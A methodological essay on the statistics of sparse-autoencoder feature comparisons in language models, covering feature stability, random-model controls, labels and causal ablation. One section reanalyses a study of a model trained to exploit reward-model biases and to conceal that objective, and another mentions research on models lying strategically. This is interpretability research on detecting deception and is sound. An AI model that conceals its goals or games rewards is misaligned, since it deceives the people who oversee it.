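Suppose the researcher repeats the running example with 100 templates, chooses features on half of them, and confirms on the other half that F is more active on average when the request is said to come from a test. The placebo pairs show no comparable change. This is good evidence of a real difference in one feature of one SAE. It does not show that another SAE would also contain F, that F reflects something the model learned, that F represents tests, or that F makes the model behave differently.

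### Would another SAE contain the feature?

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which SAE training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the seed. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer's feedforward network (the part that processes each token separately) in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found this dependence on the seed in three language models and with two datasets. ReLU SAEs were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, even when their activations were equally sparse. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's states, not a complete list of the features the model actually uses.

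Such percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. Delisle and Tan used a common rule, which treats two features as the same if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports a stricter count. It pairs the features of two SAEs one to one, once by decoder direction and once by encoder row, and counts a feature as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities exceed 0.7.

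In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used the decoder rule on 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This doesn't contradict the 30%, since the model is different and the dictionary is an eighth of the size. The average combines many features that reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group that reappeared in almost none, and relatively few in between.

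Because of the split, checking F's stability takes only three new SAEs. A feature that reappears in 95% of runs has a 99% chance of appearing in at least two of the three, while one that reappears in 5% of runs has a 0.7% chance.

Gerasimov and colleagues call features stable if they reappear in at least 95% of runs and unstable if they reappear in at most 5%. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Automatic descriptions contained the word "substring" for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. A matched-prompt study could therefore pick out many unstable features if its conditions differ in spelling or punctuation, although nobody seems to have measured this.

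Removing unstable features also damaged the SAE's reconstruction less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. This result comes from random samples of each group, so it is consistent with Delisle and Tan's finding that most of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no match, which they attribute to massive activations.

#### Same direction, different effect

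Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the similarity of two features' directions and the similarity of their activations do not limit each other. Two features can have identical directions and never be active on the same token, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together.

Suppose feature F responds to tests of any kind, but another SAE splits it into two features with the same direction as F, one for school tests and one for software tests. If the prompt pairs mention only software tests, the software-test feature shows the whole difference and the school-test feature shows none, even though both match F perfectly by direction.

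*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compares the effects of matched features from two SAE training runs. Li ablated each feature separately, removing its contribution from the model's state and running the later layers on the result, then compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the change from the first SAE's feature. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. None passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

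These models process images, and in one setting the SAEs had 552 active features per token, far more than is usual for language. The percentages may not carry over to language models, but Li's formula for the contributions themselves does. If two features have directions of length 1, the squared distance between their contributions, relative to the squared size of the first, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

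Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the activations across tokens, and $r$ is the second feature's overall activation relative to the first. The most favourable $r$ leaves a fraction $1 - (c\rho)^2$ of the first contribution's squared size unmatched. If two features only just meet the usual threshold of $c = 0.7$, this fraction is at least 51%. Reducing it to 25% requires a $c\rho$ of at least 0.87. A match at 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that two features are interchangeable.

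#### Repeating the feature or the group

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features as a group do reappear in a sense. Although the individual directions change from run to run, the space they span stays similar. A small example shows how this can happen:

| | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 2, −1)/3 |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (2, −1, 2)/3 |
| Feature 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 2, 2)/3 |

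The highest cosine similarity between any feature in the first SAE and any in the second is 0.67, so no feature has a match. But both sets of directions span the same three-dimensional space. Suppose mentioning a test raises feature 1 of the first SAE by 3. If all three features of the second SAE stay active, the same change raises two of them by 2 each and lowers the third by 1. In both SAEs, multiplying each feature's change by its direction and adding the results gives (3, 0, 0).

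What to repeat therefore depends on the claim:

- **F is a feature that other SAEs also find.** The researcher finds F's match in several other training runs and tests it on the confirmation pairs. The report should give the number of runs in which a match exists and rises.
- **The model's state differs between conditions in a way that some group of features captures.** The researcher repeats the whole selection in each SAE, adds up the selected features' contributions, and compares the average change in this sum across SAEs. Individual features do not have to match.
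- **F in this particular SAE is useful for detecting tests.** No other SAE is needed.

Running the same 200 pairs through five SAEs shows how much the result varies with the SAE. It does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, because there are still 200 pairs, not 1,000.

A claim about a group of features is easier to satisfy, especially if the group is large. The unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' study effectively span about 60% of the dimensions of the model's state. A random direction has, on average, about 60% of its squared length in a space of that size, so finding F's direction there again would mean little. The group should be small and fixed before the confirmation pairs are used. Suvorikova and colleagues make the comparison more formal by calculating the share of a group's activation that corresponds to a chosen group in another SAE. Their confidence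 intervals treat documents, not tokens, as the independent units.

### Did the model learn it?

F could rise in every SAE and still reflect only the words in the prompt. One control is to run the same analysis on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. Some versions had entirely random weights, while another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

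For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation based on text that activated the feature. The same model then received the explanation and passages with some tokens marked, and judged whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was larger in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of one-layer models in which such scores also distinguished trained models from randomised ones.

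Heap and colleagues found that features in trained and randomised models differed in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, but in the randomised models the features stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. A readable explanation is therefore poor evidence that a feature was learned, because an explanation like "active on the word *test*" is easy to write and verify for a randomised model too. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

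#### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. The paper reports a similar demonstration with BERT, an older language model, using random weights. The researchers averaged the model's states over the tokens in each of 300 film-review sentences. Several principal components of these averages were correlated with sentiment, and a simple probe could predict sentiment better than chance.

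The proposed remedy is to compare the trained model with many randomised ones. The researcher applies the same method to each model and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random models that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of random models}}$$

The paper tries this on three kinds of probe, each with 20 random models:

| Property | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer beats guessing, but none significantly beats the random models |
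| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers significantly beat the random models |
| Location of named places | Pythia-160m | The final layers clearly beat models with random layers and trained embeddings |

With 20 random models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random model does as well as the trained one, p rises to 0.095. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that training adds nothing, and the paper reports that the advantage over random models grows in later layers. Twenty random models are also too few for any positive result to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for BERT's twelve layers, which would require at least 239.

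#### What the random models have in common with the trained one

Some of what is found in a random model is real information that comes from the text, not an artefact. A random network with fixed weights gives each word its own vector, so its average state over a sentence still depends on which words occur. A probe can use this to tell reviews that contain "wonderful" from reviews that contain "awful".

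Heap and colleagues give a similar explanation for SAEs. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sum of just as few directions. An SAE that recovers these new directions describes the random network correctly. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make some inputs easier to write as sparse sums. Heap and colleagues do not determine how much each effect contributes to their main result.

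The null hypothesis of this control is that an untrained network with the same architecture would score as high under the same procedure. Rejecting it shows that training contributes to the result. It doesn't show that F represents tests, since a trained network could have a better detector for the word "test". If the null is not rejected, F still differs between the prompts, but their wording may be enough to explain the difference.

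Keeping the trained embeddings when randomising the rest of a model gives a stricter test of what the later layers add, because those embeddings already place related words near each other. The place-name experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this approach.

For F, the control needs a separate SAE for each random model, because an SAE trained on the original model wouldn't fit the random models' states. The random models then have no feature that corresponds to F, so the comparison has to use a score for the whole procedure. The largest mean difference would be a poor score, because a random model can produce a large difference from a single changed word. A better score is the number of features that are more active both on "test" than on "customer" and on "grader" than on "shopper". With random embeddings, "test" and "grader" have unrelated vectors, so few features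 should respond to both.

### Is the label right?

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. These texts don't show when the feature is inactive. A feature that is active on 15 passages about tests may be inactive on many other passages about tests.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define sensitivity as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 activating passages and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones without giving it a description of the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activated it.

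To check the quality of the generated passages, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples. The failures therefore mostly come from the features, not from poorly written passages.

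Sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider. For SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with one million. In a second comparison, wider SAEs had lower sensitivity for all seven types of SAE. A feature with a good explanation can also have low sensitivity, though few do. In one SAE with a million features, 1,347 of the features tested had an explanation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

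These averages exclude rare features and features that were no longer active after Tian and colleagues shortened the passages to about 20 tokens. This removed 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the largest, so the averages mostly describe common features that need little context. They also count any activation above zero, however small.

#### High sensitivity does not confirm a label

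The method tests whether a feature is consistent, not whether its label is correct. Suppose all 15 passages for F are about school exams. The language model will write ten more about school exams, and F may be active on all of them, giving a sensitivity of 1. But if the researcher has labelled F "tests", the label also implies that F is active on software tests and medical tests, which none of the passages cover. A feature that detects only the word "exam" could also have a sensitivity of 1.

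In early trials, Tian and colleagues found that the new passages were less likely to activate the feature when the instructions included an automatically generated description of it. They think some of the descriptions were too general.

That failure is a reason to test the label directly, using the two kinds of counterexample that Ma and colleagues used for reasoning features. Here, though, whoever writes the counterexamples should see only the label, not the activating passages. The label is too broad for F if F is inactive on many texts that fit it. If F is active on many texts that do not fit, the label describes something other than what F responds to.

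#### Why a feature can be silent when its concept is present

One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for mathematics and a specific one for algebra. Both should be active on a text about algebra, since algebra is part of mathematics. But training penalizes the number of active features, and the SAE can use one fewer by including the mathematics direction in the algebra feature. The mathematics feature is then inactive on algebra, even though the model's state still contains the information that the text is about mathematics.

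In the running example, F might be a general feature for tests while another feature covers automated grading. On the prompt "An automated grader will score the reply", the specific feature could absorb F, leaving F inactive. The pair difference for F would then be zero, or negative if F was slightly active on the other prompt. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the model does not represent automated grading as a test.

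A feature can be silent even when the model's state contains the information, because its raw value is just below the threshold, because TopK kept other features instead, or because no single feature captures the concept. To claim that the state lacks the information, the researcher should at least train a probe on the full state. A failed probe only rules out information that this kind of probe can detect.

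### Does the feature cause the behaviour?

Suppose the model's answers are also more careful in condition A. Because the researcher chose the wording and kept the rest of the prompt the same, the edit caused both the rise in F and the change in the answers. But the edit could have affected each separately, so the rise in F may not have caused the change in the answers.

In a simple example from Guo and colleagues, a state has two entries that are equal on every prompt, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Two SAE features that always rise together can behave in the same way, and more prompts of the same kind would not show which one the model uses.

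#### What activations alone cannot determine

Guo and colleagues turn this into a general result. Steering or ablating a feature usually produces a state that no prompt in the study produced. Recorded activations and outputs show how the model responds to the states that occurred, but not how it would respond to a change along a direction in which those states never varied.

Two models can therefore give identical outputs on every recorded state but respond differently to the step. Every correlation, mean difference and probe coefficient would be the same for both. The result shows that the recorded data then fit an effect of any size and either sign, unless one adds assumptions about how the model responds. Assuming that the model's sensitivity changes gradually from one state to the next is not enough, because the two models can differ by a straight-line function.

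Guo and colleagues group prompts by task, answer and length, and no group in their evaluation had more than eleven prompts. The recorded states in a group can therefore differ in at most ten independent directions, out of the thousands available in most of these models. In the median case, nearly all of the steering step lay outside those directions.

The result concerns what recorded activations can show. It does not mean that the effect is unknowable, because a researcher who has the model's weights can calculate its sensitivity directly. This sensitivity is the gradient, $\nabla F(H)$, which says how much the output $F$ changes for a small step in any direction from the state $H$. (The letter $F$ stands for the model's output here, not for the feature in the running example.) If an intervention changes the state by $\Delta(H)$, its estimated effect is

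$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

which is the step multiplied by the sensitivity and averaged over prompts. One backward pass per prompt, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for all features at once.

#### Gradients and probes against real ablations

Guo and colleagues tested this on four models, each with one SAE. The eleven tasks included naming capital cities, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. For each selected feature, they compared a prediction from the gradient with one from a probe that regressed the output on the feature's score at the last token. Then they ablated the feature and recorded whether the output went up or down.

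| Model | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign | Median size of the gradient's steering estimate, relative to the probe's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 3.2% |

The probe scored below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable estimated effect while the probe predicted almost none. Nearly all of these features were never active at the last token, the only one the probe used. The low scores therefore combine wrong signs with cases in which the probe had no activation to measure, so they do not show that reversing its predictions would work. Probes that average over all positions avoided most of this problem but still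 overstated the effects overall.

One example, chosen after the main analysis, shows how a ranking can mislead. Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first on a statistical measure of importance barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this ablation changed the model's state only a quarter as much.

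When features were steered up to about their highest observed activation, the gradient had the same sign as the actual effect for nearly all of them. At five times that strength, the gradient estimate was off by more than half of the actual effect for most features. The gradient is a good way to choose candidates, but a claim about a strong intervention requires testing it at that strength.

#### Steering and ablation on held-out pairs

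The researcher can ablate feature F in the condition A prompts of the confirmation set and check whether the answers become less careful. Adding F's direction in the condition B prompts tests whether those answers become more careful. Both interventions should change only F's own contribution, because replacing the whole state with the SAE's reconstruction would also remove everything the SAE failed to capture.

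Suppose raters score carefulness from 0 to 10, with an average of 6.0 in condition A and 5.0 in condition B. Ablating F in condition A lowers the average by 0.3, which is 30% of the difference between conditions. As with activations, the standard error has to treat templates as the independent units. But even a precise estimate of this drop does not show that the effect is specific to F, because removing any active feature disturbs the model.

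Ablating **random features** shows how large that disturbance is. The researcher randomly picks, say, 99 other features that are active about as often as F on the same prompts and ablates each one separately. If four of them lower the score by at least 0.3, the formula from the random-network test gives p = (1 + 4)/(1 + 99) = 0.05. If 40 do, p = 0.41, and F's effect is not unusual.

**Matching the edit size** makes the comparison between F and the random features fair. Ablating a feature with an activation of 20 changes the state ten times as much as ablating one with an activation of 2, if their directions have the same length. The researcher can scale each random feature's change to the same total length as F's. For steering, the researcher only needs to use the same step length for every feature.

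Guo and colleagues include one of these controls. They selected sets of up to ten features by different methods and ablated them on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in every combination of model and task, and the advantage remained after they adjusted for the size of the edit. In most combinations, the gradient sets also had larger effects than sets chosen by the difference between group means, which is the method closest to a matched-prompt ranking. None of the comparison sets was random, so these results do not show whether choosing features by mean difference is better than choosing them at random.

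The researcher should also measure something unrelated to carefulness, such as whether the answers are still fluent and correct. If ablating F makes the answers incoherent, raters may call them less careful for that reason alone.

F may play a role in the behaviour even if ablating it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases in which removing an apparently important component changed little because other parts of the model could do the same job. If either of two features is enough to make the answers careful, the behaviour will change only when both are ablated. An ablation that does change the behaviour is evidence that F contributes to it in these prompts, but not that F is the only mechanism behind it.

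## What a report must state, checked on a published comparison

A note on the forum LessWrong is a good test of the standards in the preceding sections because its author published the code along with the results. The note compares SAE features between responses that conceal a hidden objective and responses that admit it. *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend's follow-up, summarises the note's result as 43 features that "reliably differentiate concealment from confession responses".

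Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained the model, a modified Llama 3.3 70B, to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it does so. They released it as a test case for auditing methods in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The note uses 3,573 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. For each response, the code averages the model's vectors at layer 50 and encodes the average with an SAE of 65,536 features. It then tests every feature for a difference between the two kinds of response. 43 features have p-values below the Bonferroni threshold of $0.05/65{,}536 \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$.

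Much of this is good practice. The correction covers every feature. The author repeated the analysis on 57,000 examples that do not involve concealment, and again on the unmodified Llama model. The note also presents its descriptions of features as correlations rather than mechanisms, and it lists its limits, including that it examines a single layer and uses an SAE trained on the unmodified model.

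### Checking the text against the code

The text describes paired t-tests, but the code calls `ttest_ind`, which treats the two sets of responses as independent samples. If the scores have equal variances in both conditions and a correlation of $r$ within pairs, the two t-statistics are related by

$$t_{\text{paired}} = \frac{t_{\text{independent}}}{\sqrt{1-r}}$$

Ignoring a positive correlation within pairs makes the p-values too high, as in Ma and colleagues' insertion experiment, so this mistake does not weaken the main result.

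The same mistake does weaken the control on the other dataset, where the author hoped to find no difference and reports p > 0.5 for the concealment features. A correct test gives p > 0.5 only half the time for a feature that truly does not differ, so seven such features, if independent, would all exceed 0.5 in about one study in 128. The note lists seven features by number. Strong correlation within the matched pairs would explain such high values. With a correlation of 0.9, a paired t of 2.1 (p ≈ 0.04) shrinks to 0.66 in the independent-samples test (p ≈ 0.5). If the control used the same code, it may have missed real differences.

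The text also says that the 43 features are more active on concealment responses, but the code counts every feature with a small enough p-value, whether its activity rises or falls. It prints details only for features among the 20 largest increases, so a feature that was significantly less active on concealment responses would count towards the 43 without appearing in the output.

Feature 4028 is listed as passing, but its p-value of $4.47 \times 10^{-6}$ is almost six times the threshold. The published code would not have printed this feature, so the row probably comes from another version of the analysis. The feature may still belong on the list. A paired test would bring its p-value under the threshold if the correlation within pairs were at least 0.14, and Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% would keep it even with the reported p-value.

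The note also reports 54 features with p < 0.001, including the 43. That is fewer than the roughly 66 expected by chance if all 65,536 features produced valid p-values and none differed. One explanation is that most features were never active on the averaged vectors and so gave no p-value. Another is that the independent-samples test made small p-values rare. A file with the results for every feature would show whether either explanation is correct.

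### How large are the differences?

The note gives mean differences and p-values, but no standard deviations. With $n = 3{,}573$ responses in each condition, one can recover an approximate t from each p-value and then the pooled version of Cohen's d:

$$d \approx t\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Dividing the mean difference by d gives the standard deviation of the scores.

| Feature | Mean difference | Reported p | Approximate t | Pooled d | Standard deviation |
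|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 | 0.0398 | $7.29 \times 10^{-10}$ | 6.2 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | $5.28 \times 10^{-30}$ | 11.4 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 33404 | 0.0168 | $5.41 \times 10^{-8}$ | 5.4 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4028 | 0.0144 | $4.47 \times 10^{-6}$ | 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 15266 | 0.0056 | $3.95 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5.1 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 57634 | 0.0171 | $1.37 \times 10^{-3}$ | 3.2 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
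| 31388 | 0.0054 | $6.34 \times 10^{-4}$ | 3.4 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Feature 53054 has a mean difference more than three times that of feature 6725, but its scores vary six times as much, so its d is only about half as large. The last two features, which fail the Bonferroni threshold, have a d of 0.08. This is well below the usual cutoff for a small effect, yet the note calls their effect sizes moderate.

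The difference in means on feature 6725 is reliable if the pairs are independent, but the feature alone is too weak to "reliably differentiate" single responses. If the scores were normally distributed, the best cut-off would classify about 55% of single responses correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A combination of all 43 features might do better, but the note does not test one.

The independence of the pairs matters more for some features than for others. If we ignore any gain from a paired test, feature 6725 would still pass the Bonferroni threshold with a design effect of 5, but feature 53054 would fail with a design effect above about 1.55. Groups of just four related pairs with an intraclass correlation of 0.2 would produce a design effect of 1.6. The note does not report how many of the 3,573 prompts are variants of one another.

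### Concealment, or the wording of the responses?

The code passes each response to the model without the prompt that came before it. "I'm designed to be helpful" conceals something if the question was about a hidden objective, but not if it was about what the assistant can do. Without the question, the model's activations can depend only on the wording of the response and what the model learned about that wording in training. The analysis can therefore find features of concealing text, but it does not measure the model's state while the model is concealing something.

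The feature descriptions also suggest that the features respond to wording. The passages that most strongly activated feature 6725 often contained stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and those for feature 53054 often began with praise for the question. Such wording may simply be more common in the concealment responses.

Response length is another possible cause. The code's average includes Llama's start token, where Delisle and Tan found massive activations in a smaller Llama model. If that token's vector has 100 times the norm of an ordinary one, it contributes a vector of ordinary norm to an average over 100 tokens, but only half that to an average over 200. The note does not compare the lengths of the two kinds of response, so some features may differ only because one kind is shorter.

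The author also averaged over the full conversation, found that the differences disappeared, and concluded that the pattern is localised to the response. But the prompt is the same in both conditions, so including its tokens dilutes any difference. If the response makes up a fifth of the tokens, the average difference in the model's vectors shrinks to about a fifth of its value over the response alone. The published code also cuts each text off after 512 tokens. If the full-conversation run had the same limit, long conversations would have lost part or all of the response.

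The comparison with the unmodified model is the most informative control in the note, because both models read exactly the same text:

| Feature | Difference in the modified model | Difference in the unmodified model | Unmodified as a share of modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 | about 0% |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 | 12% |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 | 50% |
| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.0283 | 165% |

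The unmodified model shows half of the difference in feature 53054 even though it never learned to conceal the objective, so that half must have another source, most likely the wording. Wording alone does not explain the differences in features 33404 and 6725, since the unmodified model was given the same words and showed little or no difference. But the table has no intervals, and a claim that training changed a feature needs an interval for the change between the models.

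Training could also have changed these features without teaching the model a general representation of concealment. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* states that the release includes the model's training data. The names of the dataset and the modified weights both indicate DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other, combined with red-team training. The model was therefore probably trained on the 3,573 pairs. If so, feature 33404 could respond to text or phrases the model saw in training.

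Hoffend reports in the follow-up that deflection-associated features appear only after red-team training. That is hard to reconcile with feature 53054, which the note describes as deflection, because half of its difference was already present in the unmodified model. The two results are compatible if the follow-up refers to other features.

The note therefore supports a limited claim: on these 3,573 pairs, several SAE features have different average scores on concealing and confessing text, and training appears to have increased some of the differences. It leaves open whether the result holds for new prompts, how many of the 43 features rise, and whether any of them responds to concealment itself. Since the model and data are public, a reanalysis could address all three questions:

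1. Run each full conversation through the model, but score only the response tokens. The model then has the question, and the prompt does not dilute the score. Encode each token before averaging, and leave out the start token.
2. Group related prompts, choose features on half of the groups, and run a paired test on the other half, with groups as the independent units.
3. Repeat the test on new pairs in which the confession contains the stock phrases and the concealment does not.

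The third step matters most for the claim about concealment. If the features activate on confessions that contain the phrases, they detect phrasing. If they still activate on the concealing responses instead, the note's interpretation becomes much more credible. The first two steps need little compute, since the original run took 30 to 40 minutes on one rented GPU.

### The items to report

Most of the problems above were visible only because the code was public. The table below lists what a matched-prompt comparison should report, why readers need it, and what the note provides.

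| Item | Why readers need it | In the concealment note |
|---|---|---|
| Population of prompts | A confidence interval applies only to prompts like those sampled | Names the dataset, but not the wider set of conversations it stands for |
| Pair construction | Anything else that differs within pairs is a rival explanation | Two responses to the same prompt, without a comparison of length or phrasing |
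| Exclusions | Dropping pairs or tokens after seeing the results can create an effect | Uses all pairs, and cuts long responses at 512 tokens |
| Tokens and score | Another score can reverse the direction of the difference | Averages the response's vectors, then encodes the average |
| SAE identity | A feature number means nothing in another SAE | Gives the layer, the size and the model it was trained on |
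| Unit of analysis | Related pairs contain less information than independent ones | Treats every response as independent |
| Family of tests | The number of tests determines how many false positives to expect | All 65,536 features at one layer |
| Selection rule | Choosing the largest effects exaggerates them | Bonferroni, plus a second list of replicated features with p < 0.01 |
| Effect with interval | A p-value does not show how large the difference is | Mean differences without intervals |
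| Share of pairs | A few pairs can produce the whole mean difference | Missing |
| Results for all features | Others can apply another correction or look for duplicates | Seven features |
| Code | The text may describe a different calculation from the one that ran | Published, with the main analysis in full |

A dataset or an SAE can change after publication without changing its name, so the report should state the version of each, and of the software. It should also state the model's numerical precision. The note's code loads the model in 8-bit form, which can slightly change activations and may push a feature across its threshold if it was already close.

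A results file with one row per feature is enough for most purposes. Each row needs the mean difference, its standard error, the number of non-zero pairs, and the shares of pairs in which the feature rises and falls. For 65,536 features, the file takes up a few megabytes. A file of individual pair differences is larger, but others need it to regroup the pairs and check the unit of analysis without rerunning the model.

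### From the claim to the evidence

A complete report can still claim more than its evidence supports. This table lists the minimum evidence needed for each of six claims about feature F in the running example.

| Claim | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| These pairs | "F was more active on average in these 200 pairs" | The mean difference, with no significance test |
| Prompts of this kind | "F is more active on average when a prompt mentions a test" | An interval that treats templates as the units, from a confirmation set or with a correction for the whole search |
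| Most pairs | "F usually rises when a prompt mentions a test" | A share of pairs above one half, with an interval that also excludes one half |
| This feature specifically | "F responds to this edit more than to other edits, and more than other features do" | Placebo pairs, a direct comparison with other features on new pairs, and a match in other SAE training runs |
| This concept | "F represents being tested" | Counterexamples with the concept but not its usual words, and with the words but not the concept |
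| This cause | "F makes the answers more careful" | Ablation or steering on held-out pairs, compared with random features and edits of equal size |

A claim in one row can be true even if the claims above it are not. Ablating F could make answers less careful even if nobody knows what F represents. F's mean could also rise even if F does not rise in most pairs. But more evidence of the kind in the first three rows does not establish the claim in the last row, by the proof of Guo and colleagues.

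The row on concepts needs its own evidence because labels can fail. In an experiment on strategic lying across 38 models, *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) found that features automatically labelled for "deception" were rarely active while models were being deceptive. Steering more than 100 such features did not prevent the lying. In a separate insider-trading task, however, patterns across unlabelled features did separate deceptive responses from compliant ones. The 43 features in the concealment note may likewise show a real difference even if their descriptions are wrong.

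### How much the analyst's choices matter

The reporting table includes many details because reasonable researchers can choose differently. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from research on circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested GPT-2 Small on a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The study varied seven choices, including the discovery method, the way of disabling connections and the measure of success, and took every option from published software.

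That gave 15,840 analyses. A fixed rule turned each resulting circuit into a statement about its location (early, middle or late layers) and its size. In 8,279 analyses, no circuit met the threshold, which left 7,561 statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ statements fall into class $c$, the probability that two analyses chosen at random disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

| Comparison | Pairs of analyses that disagree |
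|---|---|
| All choices vary | 73.2% |
| All analyses use the same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Statements about location only, with circuit size held fixed | 27.1% |

The most common statement (41.1%) was that there is a large circuit in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that there is a small one in the late layers. A researcher who ran only one of these analyses would have had no sign that another defensible analysis contradicts its result.

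The figure of 73.2% overstates the disagreement about location because it also includes differences in size. The last row is fairer, although it includes 2,692 analyses with circuits of 5,000 or more edges, all of which produced the same statement. Among smaller circuits of equal size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. The circuits were still more consistent than random ones of the same size, so they carried some information.

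Some of the disagreement arose because the measures of success test different things, but 59.4% remained when the measure was the same. The statements were also spread unevenly across the four measures, with 52% coming from one of them because most circuits failed the other three.

The random seed, which selected the prompts, had almost no influence. With the seed fixed, 73.1% of pairs still disagreed. Repeating one analysis with several seeds would therefore have made an unstable result look stable.

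Méloux and colleagues found that both data and settings had large effects on the resulting circuits. They resampled the prompts 100 times for each of three models and three tasks and repeated the whole circuit search each time. Pairs of circuits from these resamples had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561. The average was about 0.8 when they used new prompts from the same generator or paraphrases instead.

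Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task about comparing years, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 10 edges, while the median circuit had 28. Their Jaccard similarity was 0.086, which corresponds to three shared edges. The difference in size alone would have limited the similarity to 0.36, and it was lower still because seven of the smaller circuit's ten edges were missing from the median circuit. The circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 20% and 19%, so performance was not a reason to prefer either.

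Neither study tested SAE comparisons, and the percentages may not carry over. For automatic explanations of SAE features, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. A matched-prompt comparison has many similar choices, and two checks can show how much they matter:

- **Vary the choices.** For feature F, three prompt scores, two token ranges and two ways of treating unusually long vectors give 12 analyses. The report should give all 12 mean differences with their intervals. They use the same pairs, so 12 positive results are not 12 confirmations. Mahale computes no p-value across his analyses for a similar reason.
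- **Resample the templates.** The researcher bootstraps whole templates, repeats the feature selection on each sample, and reports how similar the lists are. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard similarity above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. For lists of 20 features, that means sharing about 18, which is demanding. A feature that appears in 95 of 100 lists can be well supported even if the rest of the list is unstable.

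### Preregistration in practice

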